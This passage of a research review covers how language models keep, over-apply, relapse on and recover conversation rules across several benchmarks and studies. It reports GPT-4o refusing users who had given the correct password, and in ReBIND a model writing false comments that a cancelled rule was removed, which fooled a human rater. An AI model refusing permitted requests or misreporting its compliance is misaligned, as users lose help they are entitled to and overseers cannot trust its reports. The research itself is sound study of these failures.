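| Qwen3 4B | 63.4 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 87.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4o never broke the prohibition, but it also refused about one in six users who had met the condition. One of them wrote "I believe my access phrase is right" and then gave the correct phrase. The hedge may have caused the refusal, although the rule required only the phrase.

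The true rate of over-application may be somewhat lower, because the scoring program looked for the exact wording of the secret and marked an answer wrong if it revealed the secret but also repeated the password. But the prompts included an example of each correct response, and Sam and colleagues found that this made the GPT models refuse less. Models may also be unusually cautious with anything labelled confidential, so a rule about coconut might produce fewer refusals.

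In a version with several turns, the user must supply between two and ten passwords in order. Models generally became worse at turning away users with a wrong password as the number of passwords grew. The published results for this version cover only those users, so they don't show whether models also turned away more users who had every password right. Each extra turn adds another password to check, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of a harder task.

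*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023) had already combined rules about what a model must not do with rules about what it must do, in 14 scenarios where the rules apply throughout the conversation. An exception to a prohibition often creates such a pair. For example, a model may have to withhold information until the user gives a password, and then have to reveal it.

### Exceptions that the user leaves unstated

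People often expect a model to infer when a rule doesn't apply. For example, someone who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat doesn't want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a stored user profile and asked them to write messages to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. Three people had to agree on whether each preference suited the message.

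GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% and 86%, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds. All ten models could list every preference, so recall wasn't the problem.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to apply preferences rises or falls as a whole, because models that apply more suitable preferences also apply more unsuitable ones. Their figures support this only weakly. Eight of the ten models applied between 81 and 89% of suitable preferences, but between 41 and 86% of unsuitable ones. Some models were evidently much better than others at applying only the suitable ones.

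Prompting Gemini to use only preferences that suited the task reduced its misapplication rate from 86% to 13% and its correct application rate by only four points. Much of its over-application therefore seems to come from treating every stored preference as an order by default. The same prompt reduced GPT-5.2's misapplication rate less, to 22%.

These preferences are mostly about style, and the profile comes directly before the request, so BenchPreS doesn't test prohibitions or instructions given much earlier in a conversation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to long use, with simulated users who reveal their preferences over 99 sessions. Some of these preferences differ between work and private life. Models chose the right preference more often when they stored notes in files, but they also applied preferences in contexts where these didn't belong. The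 users never state their preferences outright, so this study doesn't test explicit exceptions either.

### Exceptions are hard even without a conversation

Models can make these errors even when the rule is close by. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tests reasoning about written rules in a described scenario. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 on problems with exceptions, its lowest score among the six problem types. In one case, unpaid fees accrued interest unless an exception was in effect, and the only relevant fact was an email promising a future draft. The exception shouldn't have applied, but the model applied it.

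Models also have trouble with exceptions to exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses an invented law under which people aged 60 or over don't need a flight-readiness certificate unless the mission is orbital. Models misjudged such chains when they were three levels deep. They also tended to focus on an applicant's failure to meet the main requirement and discount an exemption that would have been enough by itself, which is over-application in a legal setting.

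When a model breaks a conditional rule, it may have misjudged the condition or failed to do what the rule asks. *AGENTIF* (2025) separates the two by taking conditional rules that models had failed, deleting the condition and testing the plain rule. Misjudged conditions accounted for more than 30% of the errors. For the nut rule, the same method would compare "no nuts, but coconut is fine" with "no nuts" at turn 30. If models keep the plain ban but break the one with the exception, the exception is the likely cause.

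### Instructions that overlap

MultiTurnInstruct, an earlier benchmark, tests whether models can combine instructions from different turns (Han, 2025, *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*). Han created it because some older tests barely required models to use the conversation. On one of them, GPT-3.5-turbo scored the same whether it saw all the messages or only the last one.

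The benchmark has about 1,100 dialogues and nine tasks. In one task, the model must give a warning when a condition set in an earlier turn is met. In another, it receives a stream of commands with different priorities and must carry out each command unless it conflicts with a higher-priority one. GPT-4o's scores fell on five of the nine tasks as conversations got longer.

GPT-4o could usually repeat an earlier instruction when asked. Its answers averaged 0.82 on a word-overlap scale where 1 is a perfect match, and 61% were perfect. Han therefore attributes the decline to difficulty using the instructions rather than remembering them. Attention maps from two Llama 3.2 failures show most of the weight on the latest message. That fits Gamage's explanation of fading prohibitions, but two cases aren't enough to establish it.

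In one especially useful task, the user mentions a diet or an allergy in the first message and later makes a request with only one right answer, such as for the recipe on a list that has the fewest calories and fits the diet. Han's rules have no stated exceptions, but the design would suit the nut rule well. Suppose the list contains a cashew salad with 300 calories, a coconut dal with 400 and a tomato soup with 500. A model that follows both the rule and its exception for coconut picks the dal. One that fails to apply the ban picks the salad, and one that extends the ban to coconut picks the soup.

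Zhu and Yuan's appendix also includes a "two-constraint scope check", which applies two rules at once but doesn't give them different scopes. Models kept both rules in 26 of 34 answers (76.5%), which Zhu and Yuan take as a sign that interacting rules are harder. But models kept each rule individually in 82.4% of answers, so if errors were independent, they would have kept both in only 68%. The actual rate was higher mainly because the failures were concentrated in Gemini, which never kept both rules. The other six models kept both in 26 of 29 answers.

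### Repeating the rule, and repeating an outdated one

After a failure, Zhu and Yuan sent a reinstatement prompt that restated the rule and asked the model to resume full compliance. The models recovered fully in 49 of the 79 failed conversations, partly in 18 and not at all in 12. Gemini recovered fully in 25 of its 47.

Their stronger remedy, Structured State Anchoring, shows the model the active rule at every turn, rewrites the rule as a condition that a program can check, and has the model retry up to twice if its answer fails. The table shows success rates at turn 12, in percent.

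| Model | No help | Reinstatement | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 92 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 | 65.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96 | 97.6 | 98.4 |

Gemini's gain of 24.4 points may be too high. Most of the figures for the two remedies are impossible with the 25 answers that each model gave at turn 12, but all are possible with the 125 that each gave across all five depths. If the figures cover all five depths, Gemini's starting point should be 62.4% and its gain 16 points.

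Putting the rule in front of the model, the first step, helped most. Zhu and Yuan credit it with recovering 62% of the lost compliance, the rewriting with 14% and the retries with 24%. These must be shares of the improvement, not of the total loss, because they add up to 100% and all four models still failed sometimes. The first step alone used about 13% more tokens, while the full method used 18 to 47% more and took up to twice as long.

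The method works only if the stored rule is correct. In 35 tests, the user changed or withdrew a rule. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old rule once. When they were still shown the old rule, they followed it 26 times, for example by ending an answer with "END" after the user had asked for "DONE". When they were shown the updated rule, they never followed the old one.

Zhu and Yuan didn't test stored rules that were missing an exception, but the risk seems similar. If the system shortens the meal planner's rule to "no nuts", a model might refuse her coconut in every turn, and the automatic check might reject a correct green curry.

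## Changing or withdrawing a rule: StateWise and ReBIND

A stored list of rules goes out of date when the user changes a rule, but even without such a list, a model can go back to following the old rule. SEQUOR does not establish whether the models it tested did this when users replaced rules.

Two papers from 2026 measure relapse directly. In October, Varshney and Yadav reported that an untrained model with 8 billion parameters acted on about 11% of the formatting rules that users had withdrawn, and that most of the training they tried made this worse. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, found relapse rates of up to 40% when a model of similar size wrote code, but no relapses in two stronger models. (This is a different Zhu from the co-author of StateTrack-Bench.)

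### Active and withdrawn rules

StateWise builds its conversations from five kinds of step. The user can add a rule, amend it, revoke it, distract the model with an unrelated request or return to the task. After each turn, a program updates a list of active rules and a list of withdrawn ones. An amendment puts the new version of a rule on the first list and the old version on the second. Here is an invented example:

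| Turn | Step | User's message | Active rules | Withdrawn rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add | "Describe a dal in exactly three bullet points, without commas." | Three bullets; no commas | – |
| 2 | Add | "Now a korma, in at most 80 words." | Three bullets; no commas; at most 80 words | – |
| 3 | Amend | "Now a biryani. You can use up to 120 words." | Three bullets; no commas; at most 120 words | At most 80 words |
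| 4 | Revoke | "Now a laksa. It no longer has to be three bullets." | No commas; at most 120 words | At most 80 words; three bullets |
| 5 | Distract | "How long does cooked rice keep?" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 6 | Return | "Back to the dishes. Describe a green curry." | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Varshney and Yadav score each answer on both lists:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{active rules the answer satisfies}}{\text{all active rules}} \qquad \text{relapse} = \frac{\text{withdrawn rules the answer satisfies}}{\text{all withdrawn rules}}$$

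Suppose the answer at turn 6 is a single paragraph of 100 words with one comma. Relapse is zero, and persistence is 50% because the answer keeps to the word limit but breaks the ban on commas.

If the same paragraph had only 70 words, relapse would be 50%, because the answer would also satisfy the old limit of 80, even though the user had allowed any length up to 120. The scoring ignores an old version of a rule only if the new one implies it, as when a limit falls from 80 words to 50. Some of the measured relapse may therefore come from acceptable answers.

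Withdrawing a requirement also usually makes it optional. The user at turn 4 hasn't banned three bullet points, so an answer with three isn't wrong. If such answers are much more common than they would be without the earlier rule, the rule is probably still having an effect, but a single answer can't show this.

### Correcting for chance

An answer can also satisfy a withdrawn rule by chance. When Varshney and Yadav gave the model the same tasks without any rules, it avoided the word that the ban would have forbidden 94 to 95% of the time. So if a user lifts a ban on "very", an answer without "very" is almost no evidence of relapse. They measured this chance rate for every type of rule and counted relapse only for types with a rate of 10% or less. This excluded only the word ban, since every other type had a rate below 5%.

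The nut rule would probably fail this test too if the user asked for a curry. Asking for a satay sauce would work better because nearly every recipe includes peanuts. If the model left them out after the user had withdrawn the rule, that would be a strong sign of relapse.

The correction is incomplete, because the chance rates come from answers written without any rules. An answer written under a 120-word limit is much more likely to stay under 80 words than one written with no limit. Persistence isn't corrected for chance. While the ban on "very" is active, a model that ignores it completely would still get credit for most of its answers, so persistence can overstate how well models keep word bans.

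### An untrained model loses track of its own list

The untrained model was Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In 240 conversations, persistence fell steadily from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth. It is unclear how much of this drop is due to depth, because conversations start with one or two rules and can have three later. Relapse averaged 10.9% and stayed between 9 and 13% at every turn after a change, so the model didn't become more likely to relapse as the conversation grew longer.

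Asking the model to write out the active and withdrawn rules before each answer made every measure worse. Persistence fell from 79% to 59%, relapse rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of conversations without any error fell from 28% to 9%. The model's list was completely correct in only 0.3% of cases. The model left out rules, invented others from the content of the task, and never listed any rule as withdrawn.

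Varshney and Yadav then supplied a correct list of rules, or ledger, with every user message. They tested this on a held-out set of 300 conversations, where six of the 18 rule types never appear in the later training. A list of active rules raised persistence from 79.9% to 87.7% but didn't reduce relapse, which was 14.8% with the list and 13.0% without it. When they added the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose to 38.0%. Persistence hardly changed, so the longer list didn't make the model worse at following rules in general.

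They attribute this to priming, in which even a negative mention of an old rule makes the model more likely to act on it. Researchers have also studied this effect in the laboratory with forbidden words. The position of the mention seems to matter. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on preferences that users had updated, such as a switch from visual learning to reading. The model gave the old preference in 14.8% of answers, but this rose to 36.7% when a reminder that the preference was outdated was moved closer to the question. GPT-4o never gave the old preference in either position. The StateWise ledger came with every user message, so the withdrawn rules were always close to the request.

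### Learning to track rules didn't teach the model to obey them

StateWise trains the model in three stages. The researchers call the process self-improving because the model generates the example answers itself, and programs check them.

1. **Learning the two skills.** The model learns to summarise a conversation as a list of active and withdrawn rules, and to answer when given a correct list. It also practises single prompts with rules.
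2. **Practising on new conversations.** The model writes its own list and then an answer. Training continues only on turns where the list is exactly right, the answer obeys every active rule and it satisfies no withdrawn rule that counts towards relapse.
3. **Learning from contrasts.** The model sees pairs of answers to the same request, and training makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In about 70% of the pairs, the worse answer relapses. In the rest, it breaks an active rule.

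The table shows the results for Llama in percent. The last column is for 240 conversations that contain only rule types from the training.

| Model | Persistence, held-out set | Relapse, held-out set | Relapse, familiar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Trained only on single prompts | 84.7 | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| After stage 1 | 84.1 | 25.4 | 28.1 |
| After stage 2 | 85.3 | 24.6 | 25.8 |
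| After stage 3 | 83.4 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

After stage 2, the model's list was exactly right in 92% of turns with familiar rules, but the model relapsed more than twice as often as before training. Varshney and Yadav conclude that tracking rules and obeying them are separate skills. The lists were much less accurate with unfamiliar rules, and only 51% were correct on the held-out set. The claim that the model tracks rules "almost perfectly" therefore holds only for the types it had practised.

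The paper attributes the failure to how the second stage selects its examples. That stage discards answers that relapse, so the model trains only on good answers and gets no signal that relapsing is worse. This explains why relapse didn't fall, but not why it doubled. Self-imitation may have contributed. If training makes a model better at writing three bullet points while the rule is active, the conversation contains more answers in that format for the model to copy after the user withdraws the rule.

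Listing the withdrawn rules did no clear harm after the model had completed stage 1. On the held-out set, the version that listed only active rules relapsed in 27.6% of cases, compared with 25.4% for the version that also listed withdrawn ones. The priming seen with the "do not follow" list may therefore depend on how the model has learned to use such a list.

### What preference training changed

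The third stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It took 59 training steps and 17 minutes. The model's lists were no more accurate afterwards, but it relapsed much less. The share of held-out conversations without any error rose from 29% before training to 37%.

The 8 to 22 point reduction in relapse reported in the abstract is relative to the model after stage 2, which on Llama had become much worse than the original. Relapse on the held-out set was only 3.6 points lower than in the original model. In a second training run it was 2.7 points lower, which could be due to chance. The benefit was clearer in Qwen2.5-7B, where relapse fell from 23.0% to 14.4%.

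The improvement seems to come from the contrast between relapsing and not relapsing. Relapse stayed at about 24% when the researchers swapped the labels in half of the pairs, and rose to 28.4% when every pair contrasted breaking an active rule with keeping it. So training a model to follow current rules can also make it more likely to follow old ones.

The training also made the model worse at tasks in which rules are never withdrawn. To find a compromise, Varshney and Yadav mixed the weights of the untrained and trained models, the numbers that determine how a model responds:

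$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{untrained}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{untrained}})$$

Setting α = 0 gives the untrained model, and α = 1 gives the trained one. The table shows relapse on the held-out set and accuracy on two older benchmarks, both in percent.

| Model | Relapse | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (α = 0) | 13.0 | 72.5 | 40.0 |
| α = 0.5 | 15.2 | 70.6 | 40.7 |
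| α = 0.75 | 12.5 | 68.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained (α = 1) | 9.4 | 66.0 | 33.6 |

At α = 0.5, most of the damage disappeared, but so did the reduction in relapse. This mixture still had the most error-free conversations, 41%, because it was better at keeping active rules. Most of IFEval's rule types were missing from the training, and adding more varied instructions might have prevented some of the loss, but the researchers didn't try this. All the training results concern models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and formatting rules that a program can check, so they don't show whether the same training would help a larger model accept nuts again.

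### A cancelled function in ReBIND

Chance is much less of a problem in Zhu's ReBIND experiment. It uses 67 short Python programming tasks and adds rules that require extra, empty functions with names such as `audit_log` and `sanitize_args`. The user then cancels the `sanitize_args` rule. Programs almost never contain a function with that name by accident, so finding one after the cancellation is clear evidence that the model has gone back to following the cancelled rule.

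The table shows relapse in Alibaba's qwen3-8b, in percent. In the delayed condition, unrelated messages separate the rules from the cancellation.

| Cancellation | 2 added rules | 5 added rules | 8 added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.7 | 10.5 | 30.4 |
| Delayed | 1.1 | 23.8 | 40.3 |

Zhu's opening example is an assistant that follows a rule for several tasks and keeps following it after the user withdraws it. The experiment doesn't test this case, because its scripts contain only user messages and the model writes a single program at the end. These relapses therefore can't come from the model copying its own earlier replies.

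With eight rules, the model has to write seven similar functions and leave out one from near the start of the list. This also tests whether the model can handle an exception in a list, and it may have just continued the pattern. That would explain why relapse rises so steeply with the number of rules. It would also fit the finding that relapse didn't increase with the number of turns after the cancellation, up to the maximum of eight.

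The cancellation also creates a new prohibition, because it tells the model not to define `sanitize_args` any more and to keep the program lean. In the tests without any remedy, qwen3-8b satisfied 98.3% of the rules still in force, but with eight rules and a delay it broke this prohibition in 40% of its programs. This resembles the gap Gamage reported between requirements and prohibitions, except that here the prohibition contradicts an earlier instruction.

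Some of the programs contained false comments that the instruction had been followed. One still included the cancelled function, with a comment inside marking it as removed "as per the latest instruction". Such comments misled a human rater, who overlooked four relapses that the checking program had found. As with DriftBench's checklists, the model's own account of whether it followed a rule is unreliable.

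The two stronger models, qwen3-max and kimi-k2.7-code, never relapsed in about 600 programs each, so their true relapse rate on these tasks is unlikely to be above about 0.5%. The experiment doesn't show why they did better, and it covers only one kind of rule.

### Removing the old rule from the conversation

ReBIND's main remedy replaces the whole conversation with a new prompt that contains the task and a numbered list of the rules in force. With this prompt, the model relapsed in none of 2,968 programs. The prompt no longer contains the name of the cancelled function, so the model could relapse only by inventing it. The StateWise experiment instead added the list of active rules to a conversation that still contained the withdrawn ones, and relapse didn't fall on the held-out set.

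A new prompt has its own drawbacks. Between 6.7 and 10.6% of the answers couldn't be read as Python code, and each completed task used about 1.5 times as many tokens. For the meal planner, the prompt would also have to include everything else that still matters from the conversation, such as the dishes she has already rejected.

Zhu also tested one-sentence reminders at the end of the conversation. A note that the user had cancelled the function reduced relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%, although the statistical evidence is borderline. An irrelevant note of similar length had no such effect. The best note also included an instruction to write only the functions still required, and it reduced relapse to 4.7%.

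Both useful notes name the cancelled function, just as the "do not follow" list in StateWise names the old rules. The notes may have helped because they covered only one rule and appeared only once. The models and rules also differ between StateWise and ReBIND, so an operator can't assume that either result will hold for another system.

### Larger models also struggle when requirements change

Larger models can still handle changes poorly, even though the stronger models in ReBIND didn't relapse. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned 125 tasks, including maths, programming and database queries, into conversations in which the user replaces or withdraws requirements. Eight models fully solved 58 to 64% of the tasks when they received the final task in a single message, but only 18 to 26% in the conversations with the most changes. GPT-5.4 fell from 61 to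 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 59 to 18%.

The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 in a control test with equally long conversations but no changes, and 0.469 in conversations with changes, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. But the control gives the whole task in its first message, while the other conversations give it gradually, so some of the loss may come from having to piece the task together. The scores don't show how many failures were relapses.

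In another test, giving the model a correct list of the final requirements raised its average score from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single message. As in StateWise, the old conversation remained in the context and the correct list solved only part of the problem.

More recent models still seem to have these difficulties. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on web tasks such as finding a flight while the user revised the request. All five adjusted promptly to only 67 to 69% of the revisions. These figures don't give a relapse rate either, because many of the revisions added a requirement without cancelling anything. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Its nine models kept track of changing constraints well but had more trouble noticing that a growing request had become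 unrealistic.

### Recovery after failure in EvolIF

EvolIF, a benchmark by Jia et al., tests models while a simulated user adds, changes and removes rules and moves between topics. Its recovery score measures how often a model that breaks a rule obeys all the current rules in its next answer. GPT-5 scored highest of the ten models, at only 29%, and Mistral Large 3 scored lowest, at 16%.

These scores are low partly because a conversation stops after three failed answers in a row, so each conversation includes at least two failures to recover. A model that makes one mistake, corrects it immediately and later fails three times in a row would score only 33%.

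The failures do seem to cluster, however. GPT-5 failed in about 27% of its turns. If these failures were independent, the average conversation would last about 68 turns before three occurred in a row:

$$\frac{1-0.27^3}{0.73 \times 0.27^3} \approx 68$$

GPT-5's conversations actually lasted 19 turns on average. One likely reason is that the same difficult rule often stays in force. The ten models had a success rate of only 36% on the rule to use certain keywords an exact number of times, so a model that failed it once would probably fail it again.

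Bans on particular words had the highest success rate of the 12 groups of rules, at 89%. This seems to count against the idea that prohibitions are especially hard for models to keep, but Jia et al. don't report how often the models would have avoided those words without a ban. EvolIF also has no separate score for failed answers that followed a rule the user had removed.

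## Correcting a violation: does the repair last?

EvolIF's recovery score covers only the next answer after a failure, but a user who corrects a model usually wants the correction to last. If the meal planner objects to the cashews in her korma, she wants a new recipe now and no peanuts in the satay she asks for ten turns later.

There is little evidence on whether corrections last in a long conversation. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) collected public accounts by people who build software with AI tools, and in four of them something the user had corrected later reverted. Sato then ran short controlled trials, and the correction did not revert in any of the 23 that could be judged. Other experiments suggest that starting a fresh conversation works better than making a correction in the old one, but they didn't test prohibitions.

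The term repair comes from conversation analysis, the study of how people organise talk, where it means how speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. When someone says "No, I meant next Tuesday", the repair is complete once the listener has understood. After a model breaks a standing rule and is corrected, the repair is never complete in this sense, because any later answer can break the rule again.

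After a violation, the meal planner has several options:

- **Point it out:** "There are cashews in this."
- **Restate the rule:** "Remember, nothing with nuts, but coconut is fine."
- **Supply something checkable:** "List every ingredient and mark any that is a nut or contains one."
- **Edit the history:** go back to the korma request, change it and continue without the faulty recipe.
- **Start afresh:** open a new conversation with all her rules in the first message.

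### Checkable corrections

One of Sato's accounts comes from Peldi Guilizzoni, who founded a company that makes a tool for drawing wireframes, which are simple sketches of a screen's layout. Six written prompts failed to produce the interface he wanted. He then attached a wireframe and got a satisfactory result within two attempts.

Sato thinks the wireframe worked because it was checkable, not because it was a picture. A correction is checkable if it sets a condition that an output either meets or doesn't, without further judgement from the user. The wireframe showed how the columns related to each other and where the navigation belonged. In another account, a user submitted a picture of a game board, and the problem remained unsolved. That picture showed a position but set no condition.

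The same distinction applies to text. One user asked for a fix and a test to confirm it, and the tool repaired a defect that several earlier corrections had not fixed. Another user kept pasting in error messages, which showed that something had failed but not what a working version would do, and made little progress.

These four examples are weak evidence that checkability made the difference. Sato chose them from a small collection, and whoever classified the corrections could see from the same account whether each one had worked. The wireframe probably also contained much more detail than the written prompts.

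It's hard to tell which message fixed a problem, even with the full record. One developer published a log of 195 prompts, including nine in a row about a list selection that kept disappearing. In seven of the nine, the developer only reported that the problem persisted, and in one they described exactly when it occurred. The fix came three turns after that description, directly after a message that added no new information.

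Making a correction checkable also helps less with many prohibitions, because they are already checkable. "No nuts" is one example, and the model still broke it. A checkable correction should help more with a vague rule such as "nothing too heavy", which the user could replace with a limit on cream or calories.

### Corrections that came undone

Thirteen of Sato's 18 accounts are about software, and the other five are about general chat and text tasks. In four of the software accounts, the author recorded that a corrected element had gone back to its earlier state. Sato describes two of these in some detail.

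In one case, the tool displayed a data type as raw text. The user had this corrected, but the error returned when the tool regenerated the file in response to a request for broader changes.

The other, by Elgali, comes closest to showing a prohibition broken, corrected and broken again. His application had to store money as whole numbers of cents, so $3.50 would be 350, which in effect bans fractions. When the tool dropped this rule, he restated it in capitals. The next version followed it, but a later regeneration dropped it again. A correction can therefore work at first without lasting, even when the restated rule is checkable.

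Elgali understood only a small part of the generated code. He noticed the problem because fractional amounts appeared when the application ran. A user might not have noticed a violation with less visible effects.

Four out of 13 is not a failure rate, because people have more reason to write about a correction that did not last than about one that did. Six of the seven accounts Sato added after the first eleven describe a reversal or a related setback, compared with two of the first eleven. Sato acknowledges that reports of setbacks may have influenced the selection.

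### A shopping cart without fractions

Sato then tested a similar rule on two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5, in July 2026. Each model went through ten fresh conversations with the same four messages:

| Message | The user's request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a shopping-cart module in Python. | Provides code to work on |
| 2 | Store and compute all money as whole cents, with no float or Decimal. | Sets the rule |
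| 3 | Add a method that returns the three most expensive items. | Gives the model an unrelated job |
| 4 | Show the full current module. | Lets Sato inspect the code |

Python programs usually represent fractions with float or Decimal. Float stores most fractions only approximately, which can cause small errors in sums of money. Sato included a conversation only if the code after message 2 followed the rule. He didn't count a mention of float in a comment as a violation.

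Of the 20 conversations, two had defective records, and in one the model used Decimal right after the user banned it. In two more, the model answered message 4 by claiming that the code still followed the rule, without showing the code. The model kept to the rule in all of the remaining 15.

In ten further conversations, the user asked the model in message 3 to restructure the module by renaming the class, reordering the methods and rewriting the description. The model followed the rule at first in eight of these, and in all eight it still followed it after the restructuring.

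No failures in 15 trials doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If p is the chance of losing the rule in one trial, the chance of 15 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

For the eight restructuring trials, the same calculation gives about 0.31. The results are therefore compatible with a model that loses the rule in nearly one conversation in five, or nearly one in three after restructuring. Sato adds that the true bounds are wider, because the formula assumes independent trials but these all used the same prompts on the same models.

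Models more often failed to follow the rule at the start than stopped following it later. In three of the 28 conversations with intact records, the model didn't follow the rule when the user first stated it. In one of those three, ChatGPT later improved its answer without prompting by converting the code to whole cents while adding the method from message 3.

The test is also easier than one where the model must keep following a prohibition after being corrected for breaking it. The user hadn't set a rule when the model wrote the first module, so message 2 is a new instruction rather than a correction. Message 3 gives the model little reason to use fractions, since finding the three highest prices only requires comparing them. A request for a 15% discount would give it more reason to use them. By message 4, the model can copy code that already follows the rule.

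### Why the accounts and the test differ

Both detailed accounts attribute the losses to regeneration, in which the tool rewrites a whole file and drops an earlier correction. The models in the test also rewrote the whole module in seven of the 15 trials and, verifiably, in seven of the eight restructuring trials, but the rule survived every time. Sato concludes that rewriting within a chat does not by itself explain the losses.

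That is true if "enough" means that a rewrite usually destroys the rule. But a small risk in each rewrite would explain both results. Suppose a model loses a corrected rule in 2% of rewrites. It would get through 15 trials without a loss 74% of the time, yet in a project with 50 rewrites the chance of at least one loss would be 64%:

$$0.98^{15} \approx 0.74 \qquad 1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The 2% figure is invented, but it illustrates how a short test with few trials can easily miss a problem that people run into on long projects.

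Sato lists four other differences. The test checks the rule two turns after the user states it, but in the accounts tens or hundreds of turns could pass. The test uses one file of 40 to 100 lines instead of a project with many files. The rule has its own message, which makes it prominent. The model displays all its code, while many programming tools change files that the user doesn't look at. Most of the accounts are from 2025, so the models may also have improved since then.

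If users often fail to notice a lost correction, a tool could watch for it. Sato proposes that the tool keep a list of accepted rules, adding each rule once the user confirms that an output satisfies it. Each rule would come with a check, and the tool would report a violation as something the user can observe, such as "prices now show fractions of a cent". In July 2026, Sato read the documentation for ten features, including the rule files and automatic memories of two programming tools, Claude Code and Cursor. None of the features was documented as pairing a rule with a check or reporting violations. Nobody has built or tested the proposed list, though Zhu and Yuan's anchoring method also checks each answer against a stored rule.

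### Restating the task or starting again

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on restating and restarting, but the researchers tested what happens when a user reveals a task in pieces, not whether models keep prohibitions.

In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting will probably give three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain of 12. The example tests whether the model abandons its first answer after the user mentions the melting.

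Laban and colleagues divided about 600 tasks in this way, including programming, database queries and summaries. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, the models' scores were 39% lower, in relative terms, than when they received the whole task in one message.

To explain the drop, the researchers ran every task ten times. They call a model's 90th-percentile score its aptitude, and the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores its unreliability. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th-percentile score fell from 83 to 71 points, but its 10th-percentile score fell from 70 to 20. Most of the loss therefore came from conversations that went badly wrong rather than from a general decline in ability.

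Models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on that solution. The researchers tried two ways of repeating the information. The table shows average scores on four of the six tasks.

| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
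| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message restating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered 18% of the performance GPT-4o had lost and 31% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. Laban and colleagues report 15–20%, which matches only the GPT-4o result. Restating the pieces at the end recovered about half of the loss in both models.

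That final message resembles a correction. According to the 2026 revision by Laban and colleagues, it also tells the model that its earlier solutions were wrong. But it gives the model an extra attempt, and each conversation is scored on its best attempt, so some of the gain may be luck.

Even with that advantage, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. The main difference was the failed conversation before the list, so this is the experiment's strongest evidence for starting again. Laban and colleagues recommend that users do so, and suggest first asking the model to consolidate everything they have told it.

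Users should check that the summary lists their standing rules correctly before relying on it, since the small model that Varshney and Yadav tested almost never listed its rules correctly. If the summary left out the nut rule, the model would keep breaking it.

Newer models still have this weakness. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* repeated the comparison on five models in 2026, and all of them scored lower when the task came in pieces, by 13.7 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 22.4 points (Qwen3-14B). Training can reduce this weakness. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded a model for solving problems and for holding back when it couldn't yet answer, which raised its score from 62.6% to 75.1%.

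### Removing the faulty answer

A user who wants to keep the rest of the conversation can try to remove only the model's mistake, so that the model can't copy it in later answers.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* documents such copying in real conversations. A model judge flagged about 14% of GPT-5.2's 729 answers as contaminated by an earlier answer. The most common problem, with 39 cases, was sticking to the content or style of an earlier answer even though the user had tried to correct it or had added new details. In another case, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the model carried over a setting from the old one.

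The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer flagged any of the 96 cases they retested. This shows that the content of the earlier answers mattered, but the perfect result is less impressive because a model can't carry over a setting that isn't in its input.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* gives a better idea of the harm a repair can do. The researchers replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it regenerate only the final answer. The average score rose by just 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7. The change corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers (51%) but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong (15%).

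A user who edits the history only after noticing a mistake avoids most of the second risk, at least for that answer. The benefit also depends on the task. Scores rose by 22 points when the model issued commands to other software and fell by 13 points in programming, where later requests often build on earlier code.

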